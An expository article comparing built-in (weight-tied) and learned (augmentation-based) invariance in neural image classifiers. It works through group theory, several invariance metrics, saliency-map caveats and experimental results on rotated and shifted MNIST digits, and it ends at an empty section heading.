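# Learned and built-in invariance in neural networks, and how each holds up under distribution shift

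## What invariance is, and two ways a network can have it

In machine learning, a model is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. Invariance is useful when the change doesn't matter to the task. For example, a program that classifies galaxies by shape should put a photograph of a galaxy in the same class when the photograph is rotated. Training a neural network fits its many adjustable numbers, called weights, to examples. The network can become invariant in two ways. A designer can force certain weights to be equal, in a pattern that guarantees invariance whatever values the weights take. Or the designer can leave the weights free and train the network on transformed copies of the examples, hoping it learns to ignore the transformation.

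In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that classified images of digits, and concluded that learned invariance does not amount to built-in invariance. The answer depends heavily on what one counts as invariance, though, and researchers have used the word for several different things.

### Groups, orbits and equivariance

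A square image x can be left alone or rotated clockwise by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These four operations form a group. Doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one of the four (90 degrees and then 180 is 270), leaving the image alone is one of them, and each can be undone by one of the four (270 degrees undoes 90). A group must also be associative, which transformations always are. An action of the group is a rule that assigns a result to every operation and every image, consistently with composition, and gx denotes the result of applying operation g to image x.

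The orbit of x is the set of all images that the group can turn it into. A handwritten 4 has an orbit of four images, while a blank square has an orbit of one, since turning it makes no difference. Every image belongs to exactly one orbit, so the group divides the set of all possible images into separate families. A function f is invariant if it is constant on each family:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x.

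Some tasks require an output that changes with the input. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a classifier of cats and dogs, which should ignore a mirror reflection, with an object detector, whose boxes should rotate when the image does. The detector should be equivariant, meaning f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. Invariance is the special case where that action leaves every output unchanged.

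### Weight-tying

A four-pixel image shows how tying works. Its brightness values, listed clockwise from the top left, are (5, 0, 0, 1). A clockwise quarter-turn moves each entry one place along, giving (1, 5, 0, 0). The network has one filter, with weights (2, 1, 0, −1). To apply the filter, the network multiplies each weight by the matching pixel value and adds the results.

1. Apply the same filter to all four turns of the image. The responses are 9, 7, 1 and −5.
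2. Pool the four responses with an operation that ignores their order, such as taking the largest. The result is 9.

If the image had been turned by 90 degrees, the responses would have been 7, 1, −5 and 9, and the largest would still have been 9. The responses before pooling are equivariant because they shift cyclically by one place when the image turns. Pooling discards their order, so its output is invariant.

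The general proof is as short. Write φ for whatever the network computes from one copy, with any weights at all, and P for a pooling operation that ignores order:

F(x) = P(φ(gx) for all g in G)

F(hx) = P(φ(ghx) for all g in G) = F(x)

The second equality holds because, as g runs through the group, gh also takes each value in the group exactly once. The argument doesn't depend on the values of the weights or on where x came from, so the guarantee holds for an untrained network and an image of pure noise as much as for a trained network and a familiar digit.

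The name comes from another way to do the same calculation. Applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same number as applying the filter, rotated the opposite way, to the original. So the network can leave the image alone and store four rotated copies of each filter. In the toy example, that makes sixteen weights with only four free values, and training has to update the weights that share a value together.

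After the pooling step, the rest of the network can take any form without breaking the invariance. Kvinge and colleagues prove more generally that if an early stage is exactly invariant, so is everything computed from it. Moskalev and colleagues relied on this when they built their five-layer tied network, which tied weights only in the first layer and pooled over the group.

Pooling so early discards each feature's orientation, so a network that has detected an eye and a nose can't determine whether the two fit together as a face. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) therefore kept every layer equivariant, with feature maps that recorded orientation as well as position, and pooled over rotations only after the last convolution. On randomly rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, their network misclassified 2.28% of test images, compared with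 3.21% for one that pooled over rotations in every layer and 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network.

Ordinary convolutional networks also have tied weights, but only for shifts. They apply the same filter at every position, so moving the image moves the feature maps, apart from effects at the edges. They have no such tie for rotations. Cohen and Welling point out, however, that if such a network happened to learn rotated copies of the same filter, its stack of feature maps would be equivariant to rotation anyway. Free weights can therefore end up in a tied pattern, but it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one.

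### Averaging over the orbit

There is also a way to make an existing function invariant without redesigning its layers. Run it on every member of the orbit and take the mean:

Qf(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G,

where |G| is the number of transformations, four in the running case. For a group with infinitely many members, such as rotations by any angle, an integral replaces the sum. This is the tying scheme again, with the entire network in the place of φ and the mean as the pooling operation, so the same two lines prove that Qf is invariant.

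*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) shows that averaging also serves as a test, since f is invariant if and only if Qf = f. (The paper writes the invariant average as O and uses Q for a version that yields equivariant functions.) It also shows that Qf is the closest invariant function to f in mean squared distance, provided that the group leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Any network's output therefore splits into an invariant part, Qf, and a remainder, f − Qf, which averages to zero on every orbit. The remainder is zero everywhere for a tied network, and its size is a natural measure of how far any other network is from being invariant.

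### Data augmentation

The alternative leaves the architecture alone and changes the training data. Before each training step, a program turns each image by a randomly chosen member of the group and keeps its label. Training then minimises the average loss over the turned copies, which Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, write as

(1/n) Σ E_g[ℓ(f(g xᵢ), yᵢ)], summed over the n training examples,

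where ℓ is the loss on one example, yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, and E_g is the average over the group.

The method works with any network and requires only that someone know in advance which transformations leave the labels unchanged and be able to apply them to the inputs. The transformations need not form a group, so rotations of up to fifteen degrees are as easy to use as quarter-turns.

Augmentation also constrains the network only weakly. The loss compares the network's output for each turned copy with the correct label, not with its outputs for the other copies. Suppose that the logits, the raw class scores, favour the class "3" by a margin of 10 for an upright 3 and by a margin of 20 for the same 3 on its side. The loss is close to zero in both positions, so training does almost nothing to bring the two sets of scores together. The loss also contains no term for images outside the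 training set. Lyle and colleagues point out that augmentation minimises a symmetrised risk, which is not the same as looking for a symmetric function. They prove that the two aims coincide for a linear model with a strictly convex loss, where the best weights are themselves invariant, but deep networks are neither linear nor trained on a convex problem.

An augmented network may still be invariant. Lyle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which augmentation made networks more invariant than training on the original data did. But augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance, so one has to decide what to measure and then measure it.

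### What "the network is invariant" can mean

A classifier turns an image into logits, then into probabilities by the softmax function, and then into a single label. Invariance can be defined at each of these three stages, and a fourth definition concerns how the network arrived at the answer. The pairs of logits below are for a two-class problem.

| What stays the same | Condition | Logits for an image and its quarter-turn |
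|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | The same class has the highest score | (2, 0) and (5, 0) |
| Probabilities | The softmax outputs are equal | (2, 0) and (7, 5) |
| Logits | f(gx) = f(x) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Basis for the decision | The same parts of the pictured object drive the output | The logits do not show it |

In the first row, the label stays the same while the probability of the first class rises from about 0.88 to 0.99. In the second row, the probabilities are identical because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which doesn't change when 5 is added to both. Equal logits imply equal probabilities, and equal probabilities imply the same label, but in both cases the converse is false.

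The fourth sense does not fit neatly into this order. Researchers usually examine it with a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Two inputs can have matching maps but different logits, or equal logits but different maps. For example, a network might produce identical logits for an upright 3 and a sideways 3 while relying on the upper curve of one and the lower curve of the other.

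A tied network cannot do this, at least for the simplest saliency map, the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) gives the result. If f(gx) = f(x) for all x, differentiating both sides gives gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x). A quarter-turn only rearranges pixels, so gᵀ undoes g and ∇f(gx) = g∇f(x), which means the map turns with the image. Differentiating requires the equality to hold at images near x as well as at x, because a gradient describes how f changes around a point. If the logits were equal only at scattered training images, that equality would not constrain the gradients.

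The four claims are also ambiguous about the range of inputs, since each can be about images like those in training or about every possible image. A mathematician means the wider range, but Kvinge and colleagues defend the narrower one because a user may care only about the data the model will encounter.

Moskalev and colleagues use "genuine" invariance to mean the invariance that weight-tying provides. They don't define it separately, and they use tied networks as the standard for judging others. In effect, the term combines the strict ends of both scales, requiring equal logits and the same basis for the decision on any input. It still describes behaviour more than construction, because they describe a network with free weights as coming close to it. "Built-in" is a more neutral name for what the architecture guarantees. A user who needs only stable labels on familiar data may not need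 such strong invariance.

### Invariant and wrong

The range of inputs matters because the inputs a network receives in use often differ from its training inputs, which is called distribution shift. Some shifts stay within the orbits of the training images, such as when a network trained on upright digits is given sideways ones. Others lead to new orbits, such as when a network trained on digits is given pictures of clothes. Tying fully handles the first kind if the tied group contains the transformation. For the second kind, tying guarantees only that the output will be the same for all four turns of the new image.

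That output may be useless. A tied digit classifier shown a shoe will be perfectly invariant, returning the same wrong digit in all four positions. A function that returns "3" for every input is invariant too. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks that learned the property or had it built in, so a low invariance error is not evidence of a good classifier.

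A symmetry can also be wrong for the task. For example, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses digits to distinguish three cases under a half-turn. The symmetry is correct for a 0, because the label stays the same, and incorrect for a 6. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 lies outside the data, so the data can't be used to test the assumption.

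Wang and colleagues also calculate the minimum error that an incorrect symmetry causes. An invariant classifier has to give a whole orbit one label, so the best it can do is choose the most probable label in that orbit and misclassify the rest. If an orbit holds two images that occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 and have different labels, the classifier must be wrong at least 30% of the time. If sixes and nines each made up a tenth of a collection, and every upside-down six matched some nine, the minimum error rate would be 10%.

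The rotated handwritten digits that Cohen and Welling used include both sixes and nines, yet a network designed to ignore quarter-turns got only 2.28% of the images wrong. This suggests that most people's nines don't look like their sixes turned upside down. Moskalev and colleagues nevertheless left the 9 out of their digit experiments, and Kvinge and colleagues kept only the digits 0 to 8. Without the 9, a network is right to ignore rotation, and the conflict between 6 and 9 cannot explain its mistakes.

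## How invariance is measured: probabilities, logits and saliency maps

The easiest way to test a classifier for invariance is to transform the test images and see whether its accuracy falls. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) lists many earlier studies that did this, including one that plotted accuracy against the object's position in the image. But accuracy mixes up invariance with correctness, and a network can have either without the other. Measuring invariance itself requires comparing the network's output for the transformed image gx with its output for the original x, whatever the true label is.

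Moskalev and colleagues make this comparison with three measures: one for the probabilities, one for the logits and one for the saliency map.

### Probabilities and logits

Write u for the softmax probabilities that the network gives to x, and q for those it gives to gx. The predictive distribution invariance error is the average, over the images x in a dataset and the transformations g in the group, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

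D_KL(u ‖ q) = Σ u_k log(u_k / q_k), summed over the classes k.

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are equal. The logit invariance error is the average over the same images and transformations of

½ ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²,

which is half the squared distance between the two lists of logits. (Moskalev and colleagues write both measures as sums but describe them as averages, which are easier to compare between datasets.)

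The two errors can disagree wildly, as these two-class examples show.

| Logits for x | Logits for gx | Logit error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (7, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (5, 0) | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| (20, 0) | (40, 0) | 200 | 0.00000004 |
| (20, 0) | (0, 20) | 400 | 20 |

Changing the logits from (20, 0) to (40, 0) doesn't affect the classification, since the network was already almost certain of the first class. Changing them from (20, 0) to (0, 20) makes it almost certain of the second class instead. The logit error is only twice as large for the second change, but the KL divergence is about 500 million times as large.

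A little algebra explains the pattern. Let d_k be the change in logit k when x becomes gx. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives

D_KL(u ‖ q) = log(Σ u_k e^(d_k)) − Σ u_k d_k.

If every logit rises by the same constant c, both terms equal c and the divergence is zero. For small changes, the expression is approximately

½ Σ u_k (d_k − d̄)², where d̄ = Σ u_k d_k.

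The logit error is ½ Σ d_k². The KL divergence differs in that it subtracts the average change d̄ from each d_k and weights each class by its probability. When nearly all the probability is on one class, d̄ nearly equals the change in that class's logit and the other classes have almost no weight, so the KL divergence is small.

Moskalev and colleagues call the logit error the stricter measure, since equal logits guarantee equal probabilities but not the reverse. A similar guarantee holds when the logits are not equal. The function log Σ e^(z_k) has a second derivative of at most ½ in any direction, so the KL divergence is at most half the logit error, however much the logits change. A small logit error therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the logits can differ widely even when the KL divergence is small.

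Users act on probabilities, but the distribution error isn't the only one that matters in practice, because a tiny distribution error may merely reflect high confidence. Suppose that on blurrier images every logit shrinks to a tenth of its size, so that the logits for x go from (20, 0) to (2, 0) and those for gx from (40, 0) to (4, 0). The predicted labels don't change, and the logits for gx are still twice those for x. But the KL divergence rises from 0.00000004 to 0.13, and the logit error falls from 200 to 2. Both errors therefore depend on the general size of the logits, in ways that have nothing to do with the group, so comparing two networks with very different logit sizes can mislead in either direction.

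Dividing by the size of the logits helps. Moskalev and colleagues use the ratio ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖² / ‖f(x)‖² in one of their training penalties, and for this pair it equals 1 both before and after the shrinking. But adding a constant to every logit changes the ratio without changing the probabilities. For example, adding 100 to the logits (2, 0) and (5, 0) lowers the ratio from 2.25 to 0.0004 because it makes the denominator much larger. Subtracting each output's mean logit before the comparison would fix this.

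### Distance from the orbit's average

Both errors use x as the reference point, so they depend on the orientation in which the dataset stores each image. For example, the toy filter from the previous section gave responses of 9, 7, 1 and −5 to the four turns of an image. If each response is the single logit of a network that doesn't pool, the average logit error over the four turns is 33 when the dataset holds the copy with response 9, and 17 when it holds the copy with response 1.

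If all four copies are equally common in the data, the error is 30. This equals the average squared distance of the four responses from their mean, 3, because half the average squared distance between two random members of a collection always equals the members' average squared distance from the mean. So when every orientation is equally common, the logit error is exactly the mean squared size of f − Qf, the remainder after orbit averaging. The KL divergence also depends on the reference point because it isn't symmetric. It is 0.24 from (2, 0) to (5, 0) and 0.10 from (5, 0) to (2, 0).

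Kvinge and colleagues avoid the issue by comparing every output with the orbit's average from the start. They call their measure the G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED, where G is the group. Applied to invariance, it is

(1/(|D||G|)) Σ m(f(gx), f̂(x)), summed over all x in the dataset D and all g in G,

where f̂ is the orbit average Qf under another name and m is any measure of distance between outputs. (The general version handles equivariance too, and there the mean covers only the transformations that should leave the output alone.)

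The softmax G-EED takes f to be the network's probabilities and m to be the KL divergence. Unlike the distribution error of Moskalev and colleagues, it has an upper bound, because the average divergence of several distributions from their mean can't exceed the logarithm of the number of distributions. For the eight rotations that Kvinge and colleagues mostly used, the bound is log 8, or about 2.1. If a network is confident of one class in half the positions and of another class in the other half, each distribution diverges from the mean by log 2, or 0.69, no matter how extreme the logits are. In the distribution error, which uses x as the reference, the same reversal could contribute 20 or 200, so a few confident reversals can dominate that measure but not the softmax G-EED.

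The latent form applies to the features that a network computes just before its final classifying layer. Write f₁ for the part of the network that produces these features. Then

latent G-EED = (1/M) × the average of ‖f₁(gx) − f̂₁(x)‖,

where M is the average distance between the features of different images. Without M, the measure would be almost meaningless. Multiply all the features by 100 and divide the weights of the final layer by 100, and the network computes exactly the same outputs as before, while the undivided measure is 100 times larger. M also captures something that one wants to know about features. Two networks might scatter the four turns of a digit equally widely, but if one of them puts other digits much further away, it has done more to keep the orbit together.

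The choice of distance affects the result, as does the choice of divisor. Kvinge and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and it reversed the ranking of tied and ordinary networks on rotated digits.

### What agreement between saliency maps can establish

The third measure of Moskalev and colleagues is the saliency invariance similarity. Let m(x) be the saliency map of image x. The procedure is to compute the map of gx, turn it back to the original orientation and average the cosine similarity of the two maps:

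cos(m(x), g⁻¹m(gx)), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A value of 1 means the maps are the same apart from overall strength, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one logit with respect to the pixels. As the previous section showed for quarter-turns, the gradient of an invariant network turns with the image, so the realigned maps match exactly. The same holds for any orthogonal transformation (one that preserves distances between images), such as a reflection or a cyclic shift. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a more general rule, ∇f(gx) = (g⁻¹)ᵀ∇f(x), which also covers transformations that aren't orthogonal. For example, if doubling the brightness never changes the output, it halves the gradient.

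A network is therefore not invariant if its realigned gradients disagree at even one image.

Suppose that ∇f(gx) = g∇f(x) for every possible image x and every g in a finite group of orthogonal transformations. To see whether this agreement between saliency maps proves that f is invariant, fix g and consider the difference h(x) = f(gx) − f(x).

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of h is gᵀ∇f(gx) − ∇f(x). Substituting g∇f(x) for ∇f(gx) makes this gᵀg∇f(x) − ∇f(x), which is zero because gᵀ undoes g when g is orthogonal.
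2. So h has the same value c at every image, and f(gx) = f(x) + c.
3. Applying g repeatedly adds c each time. In a finite group, some number n of repetitions returns the image to where it started, so nc = 0 and c = 0.

Full agreement everywhere therefore implies invariance. The third step can fail for an infinite group. For example, the function f(x) = x has the same slope everywhere, but the shift x → x + 1 changes its value, and repeating the shift never returns x to its starting value.

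Cosine similarity doesn't test full agreement, though, because it ignores the lengths of the two gradients. Suppose a network takes images of two pixels, (a, b), the group contains the left–right flip, and the logit f is (a − b)² when a is at least b and 3(a − b)² otherwise. The image (1, 0) has logit 1 and gradient (2, −2). Its flip (0, 1) has logit 3 and gradient (−6, 6), which becomes (6, −6) after realignment. The cosine between (2, −2) and (6, −6) is 1. It is also 1 for every other image whose two pixels differ, so this network would score perfectly on saliency agreement even though its logit triples when a flip moves the darker pixel to the left.

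Crabbé and van der Schaar also use cosine similarity. They argue that the scale of importance scores doesn't matter, because rescaling them leaves the ranking and relative importance of the pixels unchanged. This is a good reason to use cosine similarity when checking whether two explanations agree, but a poor one when testing whether the function is invariant, because a difference in scale is then the sort of failure the test should detect.

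### How much depends on the recipe

Moskalev and colleagues don't use the plain gradient. They use integrated gradients, a method that starts from a baseline image x̄, usually a blank one, moves in a straight line to x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt,

where ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. They take the absolute values of the result for the target class, apply a threshold at 0.9 of the map's maximum to remove the weaker values, and smooth what remains with a Gaussian filter three pixels wide with a standard deviation of 1. They describe the choice of saliency map as "a hyperparameter", meaning a setting that the experimenter picks.

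For an invariant network, the recipe makes no difference. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that such a network's integrated gradients turn with the image if the group leaves the baseline unchanged and the transformations only rearrange pixels. The straight line from the baseline x̄ to the turned image gx is then a turned copy of the line from x̄ to x, so the gradients along it are turned copies too. Multiplying pixel by pixel gives the same result before or after a rearrangement. A blank baseline and quarter-turns satisfy both conditions. Taking absolute values, thresholding and smoothing with a symmetric filter all preserve the match, so a tied network must score 1, and a score clearly below 1 shows that a network isn't invariant.

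Each step of the measurement procedure changes the scores of networks that are only partly invariant, and some of the changes are large.

Taking absolute values of the attributions removes the sign of the evidence. Suppose the logit for the two-pixel image is f(a, b) = a − b. For (1, 0), the logit is 1 and the integrated gradient from a blank baseline is (1, 0). For (0, 1), the logit is −1 and the integrated gradient is (0, −1), which becomes (−1, 0) after realignment. The cosine between the two aligned maps is −1, which means total disagreement. With absolute values it becomes 1, which means total agreement, even though the network's answer has reversed.

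Integrated gradients would be an excellent test if their signs and sizes were kept, because their entries always add up to f(x) − f(x̄). If the full signed maps of x and gx match, their sums match too, and since both use the same baseline, the logits f(x) and f(gx) must be equal for that x. Taking absolute values or using the cosine removes this guarantee.

The threshold can raise or lower the score. Suppose one map has values of 1.00 and 0.85 at two distant pixels, and the realigned map has 0.85 and 1.00 at the same pixels. Their cosine is 0.99 before thresholding and 0 afterwards, because each map keeps only its own peak. Now suppose two maps share a single peak of 1.00, but each also has three values of 0.80 where the other is zero. Their cosine is 0.34 before thresholding and 1 afterwards, because only the shared peak remains.

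Smoothing then raises the similarity of maps whose surviving pixels are close but don't coincide. If each map has one surviving pixel, the filter spreads it into a small blob, and the cosine depends on how far apart the blobs are. It is about 0.70 for neighbouring pixels in the same row, 0.21 for pixels two apart and 0 for pixels three or more apart. These values depend on the filter's width.

Some such processing is probably necessary, because maps of absolute values have no negative entries, so even unrelated maps overlap. If the entries of two large maps were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, their cosine would be about 0.75. Thresholding lowers that chance level, but one still can't interpret a score of 0.5 without knowing what two unrelated maps would score under the same processing. Comparing a map with itself always gives 1, so including the identity among four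 rotations would guarantee an average of at least 0.25 for maps without negative values. Moskalev and colleagues report a lower average, so they evidently left the identity out.

### Saliency maps that follow the image instead of the network

A more basic worry is that some saliency maps reveal little about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. In another, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains the network's decisions should change in both cases. Some methods were independent of both the model and the process that generated the data, and they compared these methods to edge detection, which finds the outlines in a picture without any training.

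*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews these tests and notes that only two of the methods fully passed. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps for a handwritten 0 even when the network had been trained on random labels and classified no better than chance.

Saliency agreement is biased towards high scores when the saliency map depends heavily on the image itself. A method that simply returned the image's outlines would give every network a score of 1, even one with no invariance, because the outlines turn with the image and the two maps are identical after realignment. Real methods aren't this bad, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that when the gradient is multiplied by the input, the outline of a photographed bird stays visible throughout the randomisation of the network's weights. Integrated gradients also involve a multiplication,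 by the difference between the input and a baseline, x − x̄. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a value of zero, so the map of a white digit on a black background can only highlight the digit's strokes.

As controls, one could compute the score for the same network with randomised weights and compare an image's map with that of a different image from the same class. If these scores were nearly as high as the original, the agreement would have little to do with what the network had learned. The control needs a calculation because, as Adebayo and colleagues found, visual assessment alone can mislead. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* adds that some numerical scores distinguished the maps from before and after randomisation even though the maps looked alike.

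Saliency maps can also disagree when the network is invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar took networks that they knew to be invariant and tested whether saliency methods respected this. One network classified pictures of clothing and was exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. They explained it with Gradient Shap, which also averages gradients but draws its baseline at random. In five examples chosen to show failures, the cosine between the realigned maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the predictions were the same. The random baseline broke the first of the two conditions for integrated gradients. Low agreement therefore counts against a network only if the saliency method would give full agreement for an invariant network.

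Even with a sound method, saliency maps can agree poorly when the model's outputs barely differ. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked networks with a strong but inexact bias towards invariance under rotations and reflections. During training, the predictions remained almost invariant, but the gradients largely stopped turning with the image. They saw a similar breakdown in convolutional networks trained on randomly shifted data. They advise against assuming a linear relationship between a model's invariance and that of its explanations.

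The reason is that a function with small values can have steep slopes. Suppose f(gx) and f(x) differ by 0.001 × sin(1000z), where z is the brightness of one pixel. The outputs never differ by more than 0.001, which no user would notice, but the slope of the difference reaches 1 and can change the gradient completely. Integrated gradients average gradients along a path, which smooths out some of this variation, but not necessarily all of it.

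Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared saliency agreement with how much each map changed under tiny perturbations of any kind. For a network trained on shifted heart recordings, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.23 to −0.62 across five methods, and was strongest for integrated gradients. Examples whose maps changed more under these perturbations tended to have lower agreement under shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider the correlation too weak to make either measure redundant, which seems right, but low saliency agreement may partly reflect the map's general sensitivity to small changes rather than anything specific to the group.

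Saliency agreement is thus useful for showing that a network hasn't reached the invariance of a tied one. It's much less useful for measuring how far the network is from that invariance, or for predicting how much its outputs will change.

### Insensitivity and relative measures

The distribution and logit errors both fall whenever the network responds less to its input, whatever the reason, and no choice of saliency method can fix this. For example, multiplying the logits by 0.01 reduces the logit error by a factor of 10,000. This is why a constant function looks so invariant, and probably why a network with random weights does too.

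To separate knowledge of a symmetry from general dullness, one can ask whether the network responds less to the transformation than to other changes of the same size. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, did this for diffeomorphisms, which are smooth deformations that stretch and bend an image without tearing it. Their relative stability is

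R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩,

where τx is the deformed image, η is random noise and the angle brackets stand for a typical value over images and perturbations. They scale the noise so that it moves the image as far, in pixel values, as the average deformation does. If R is 1, the network reacts to deformations just as it reacts to noise. If R is 0.01, its squared response to deformations is a hundred times smaller. Multiplying the logits by any number changes the numerator and the denominator equally and leaves R the same. For a constant network R is 0/0, which is a better answer than a perfect score.

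Petrini and colleagues found that R was close to 1 before training for every architecture and dataset they tested, so the untrained networks had no special tolerance of deformations, however small their responses were. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks. It stayed near or above 1 in most tests of an early convolutional design, and it grew during training for a plain fully connected network. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the test error was about 0.2√R, so an R of 0.01 went with an error of about 2%. The correlation between log R and log test error was 0.97.

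Petrini and colleagues split R into D/G, where D measures the response to deformations and G the response to noise, each relative to the typical difference between the outputs for two test images. D alone predicted much less than R. More training data always increased G, but D went up in some cases and down in others. The better classifiers were more sensitive to noise. They suggest that this is because a good classifier has to change its output steeply near the boundary between two classes.

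*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that training lowers sensitivity to deformations and raises sensitivity to white noise, and that the two effects go together. The paper attributes the extra noise sensitivity to noise that accumulates as the network pools its responses.

A fall in R is therefore ambiguous. R drops from 1 to 0.01 if the response to deformations shrinks a hundredfold, but also if that response stays the same while the response to noise grows a hundredfold. In the second case, the network has become more selective, but deforming an image changes its output as much as before. Studies that report R should also report both responses.

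Applying the idea to rotations isn't straightforward either. Petrini and colleagues used deformations that moved pixels by about one pixel's width, but a quarter-turn changes an image far more. If a white digit on black barely overlaps its rotated copy, the distance between the two images is about 1.4 times the length of the digit's pixel vector. Noise of that size would obscure the digit, so the denominator would measure the response to nearly pure static.

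For large transformations, the natural comparison is with other real images, and the divisor M in the latent G-EED provides it. A network that maps everything to nearly the same point has a small spread within each orbit, but also a small M. The softmax G-EED and the distribution and logit errors have no such divisor, so the same untrained network can look invariant by one measure and not by another.

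The use of a divisor predates these studies. Quiroga and colleagues describe a measure that Goodfellow and others proposed in 2009 for single units in a network. It divides how often a unit responds to transformed versions of chosen images by how often it responds to images in general, so a unit does not score higher just because it is always on or hardly ever on. Quiroga and colleagues object that the measure needs a threshold for what counts as a response, and that the usual threshold, which the unit exceeds for 1% of images, has no justification.

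### Every score is an average over chosen inputs

All of these measures average over a set of images, so a score depends on both the network and the dataset. Invariance is defined over every possible image, which no finite test can check.

Kvinge and colleagues prove that, for a continuous network and a true distance, the deviation is zero if and only if the network is equivariant almost surely on the chosen distribution, meaning everywhere except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The same reasoning works for invariance. A deviation of zero places no limit on what the network does with images that the distribution never produces. A tied network is invariant on those images too, because the proof of its invariance doesn't depend on a distribution.

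Real tests also use a finite sample. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen images for most of their measurements, and found that using more didn't substantially change the results. A sample of that size is fine for estimating an average, but it can't rule out rare failures. If none of the 50 images shows a failure, the true failure rate could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

Averages also don't show how the error is distributed. An error of 1 on every image has the same mean as an error of 100 on 1% of images, but the first might never change a label, while the second might change the label of that 1% when the images are rotated. Petrini and colleagues report medians in their main results because these better reflect typical behaviour, but a median would not reflect the large errors on the 1% at all. Someone who needs a guarantee would want the worst case over the orbit,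 or at least the share of images whose label changes.

The transformation itself can add to the error. A 45-degree rotation doesn't map the pixel grid onto itself, so new pixel values have to be interpolated, and even a network designed for such rotations won't give exactly equal outputs. Kvinge and colleagues put a circular mask over their images so that the corners wouldn't reveal the rotation, and they suspect that interpolation caused some of the remaining error. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested only quarter-turns and reflections in their rotation experiments to avoid this problem. Moskalev and colleagues used quarter-turns and cyclic shifts, which only rearrange pixels, so interpolation adds no error to their measurements.

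The dependence on chosen inputs is useful in practice, because anyone who deploys a network can measure its invariance on the images it actually receives. The distribution error, the logit error and the G-EED all compare the network with itself, so none of them needs correct labels. The images only have to be collected and transformed, so invariance can be measured before enough of them have been labelled to measure accuracy.

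## What networks trained on transformed data learn inside

Moskalev and colleagues found that weight-tied networks and networks trained on augmented data classified digits almost equally well, but that their logits and saliency maps behaved very differently.

The networks were perceptrons, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. They had five layers, 128 units in each hidden layer and about 230,000 parameters. The images were MNIST digits without the 9, padded with blank pixels to 36 by 36, with 10,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. One set of experiments used the four quarter-turns. Another used three horizontal cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. The tied networks also trained on transformed images, so augmentation alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of network. The results are averages over four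 random seeds.

| Group | Network | Accuracy (%) | Logit error | KL divergence | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotations | Tied | 94.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four rotations | Augmented | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Three shifts | Tied | 96.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three shifts | Augmented | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

For rotations, the accuracy gap is 0.6 percentage points, about as large as the spread of 0.5 between augmented runs. The augmented networks' logit errors varied by only 5 to 7 between runs, so the choice of random seed doesn't explain why they are above zero. The logit error is half a squared distance, so an error of 98.6 means that a rotation typically moved the vector of nine logits by a distance of about 14.

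Moskalev and colleagues describe the average KL divergence of 0.3 as "moderately low". But that average could come from a mild change in the prediction on every image, or from no change in 98.5% of comparisons and a confident reversal, with a divergence of 20, in the other 1.5%.

A movement of 14 would be modest if the logit vector typically had a length of 100, but very large if it had a length of 15. Without knowing the typical size of the logits, we can't conclude from 98.6 and 50.8 that the networks learned shifts twice as well as rotations. The zeros for the tied networks can be interpreted without knowing that size.

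The choice of network matters too. A perceptron's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so an upright 3 and a sideways 3 reach the first layer through largely different weights. It may therefore relate the two less easily than a convolutional network would. The tied version ties weights only in its first layer, so it is a poor stand-in for networks that preserve information about orientation through many layers. Any exactly tied network would get the same perfect invariance scores, but its accuracy might differ.

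### Scattered turns of the same digit

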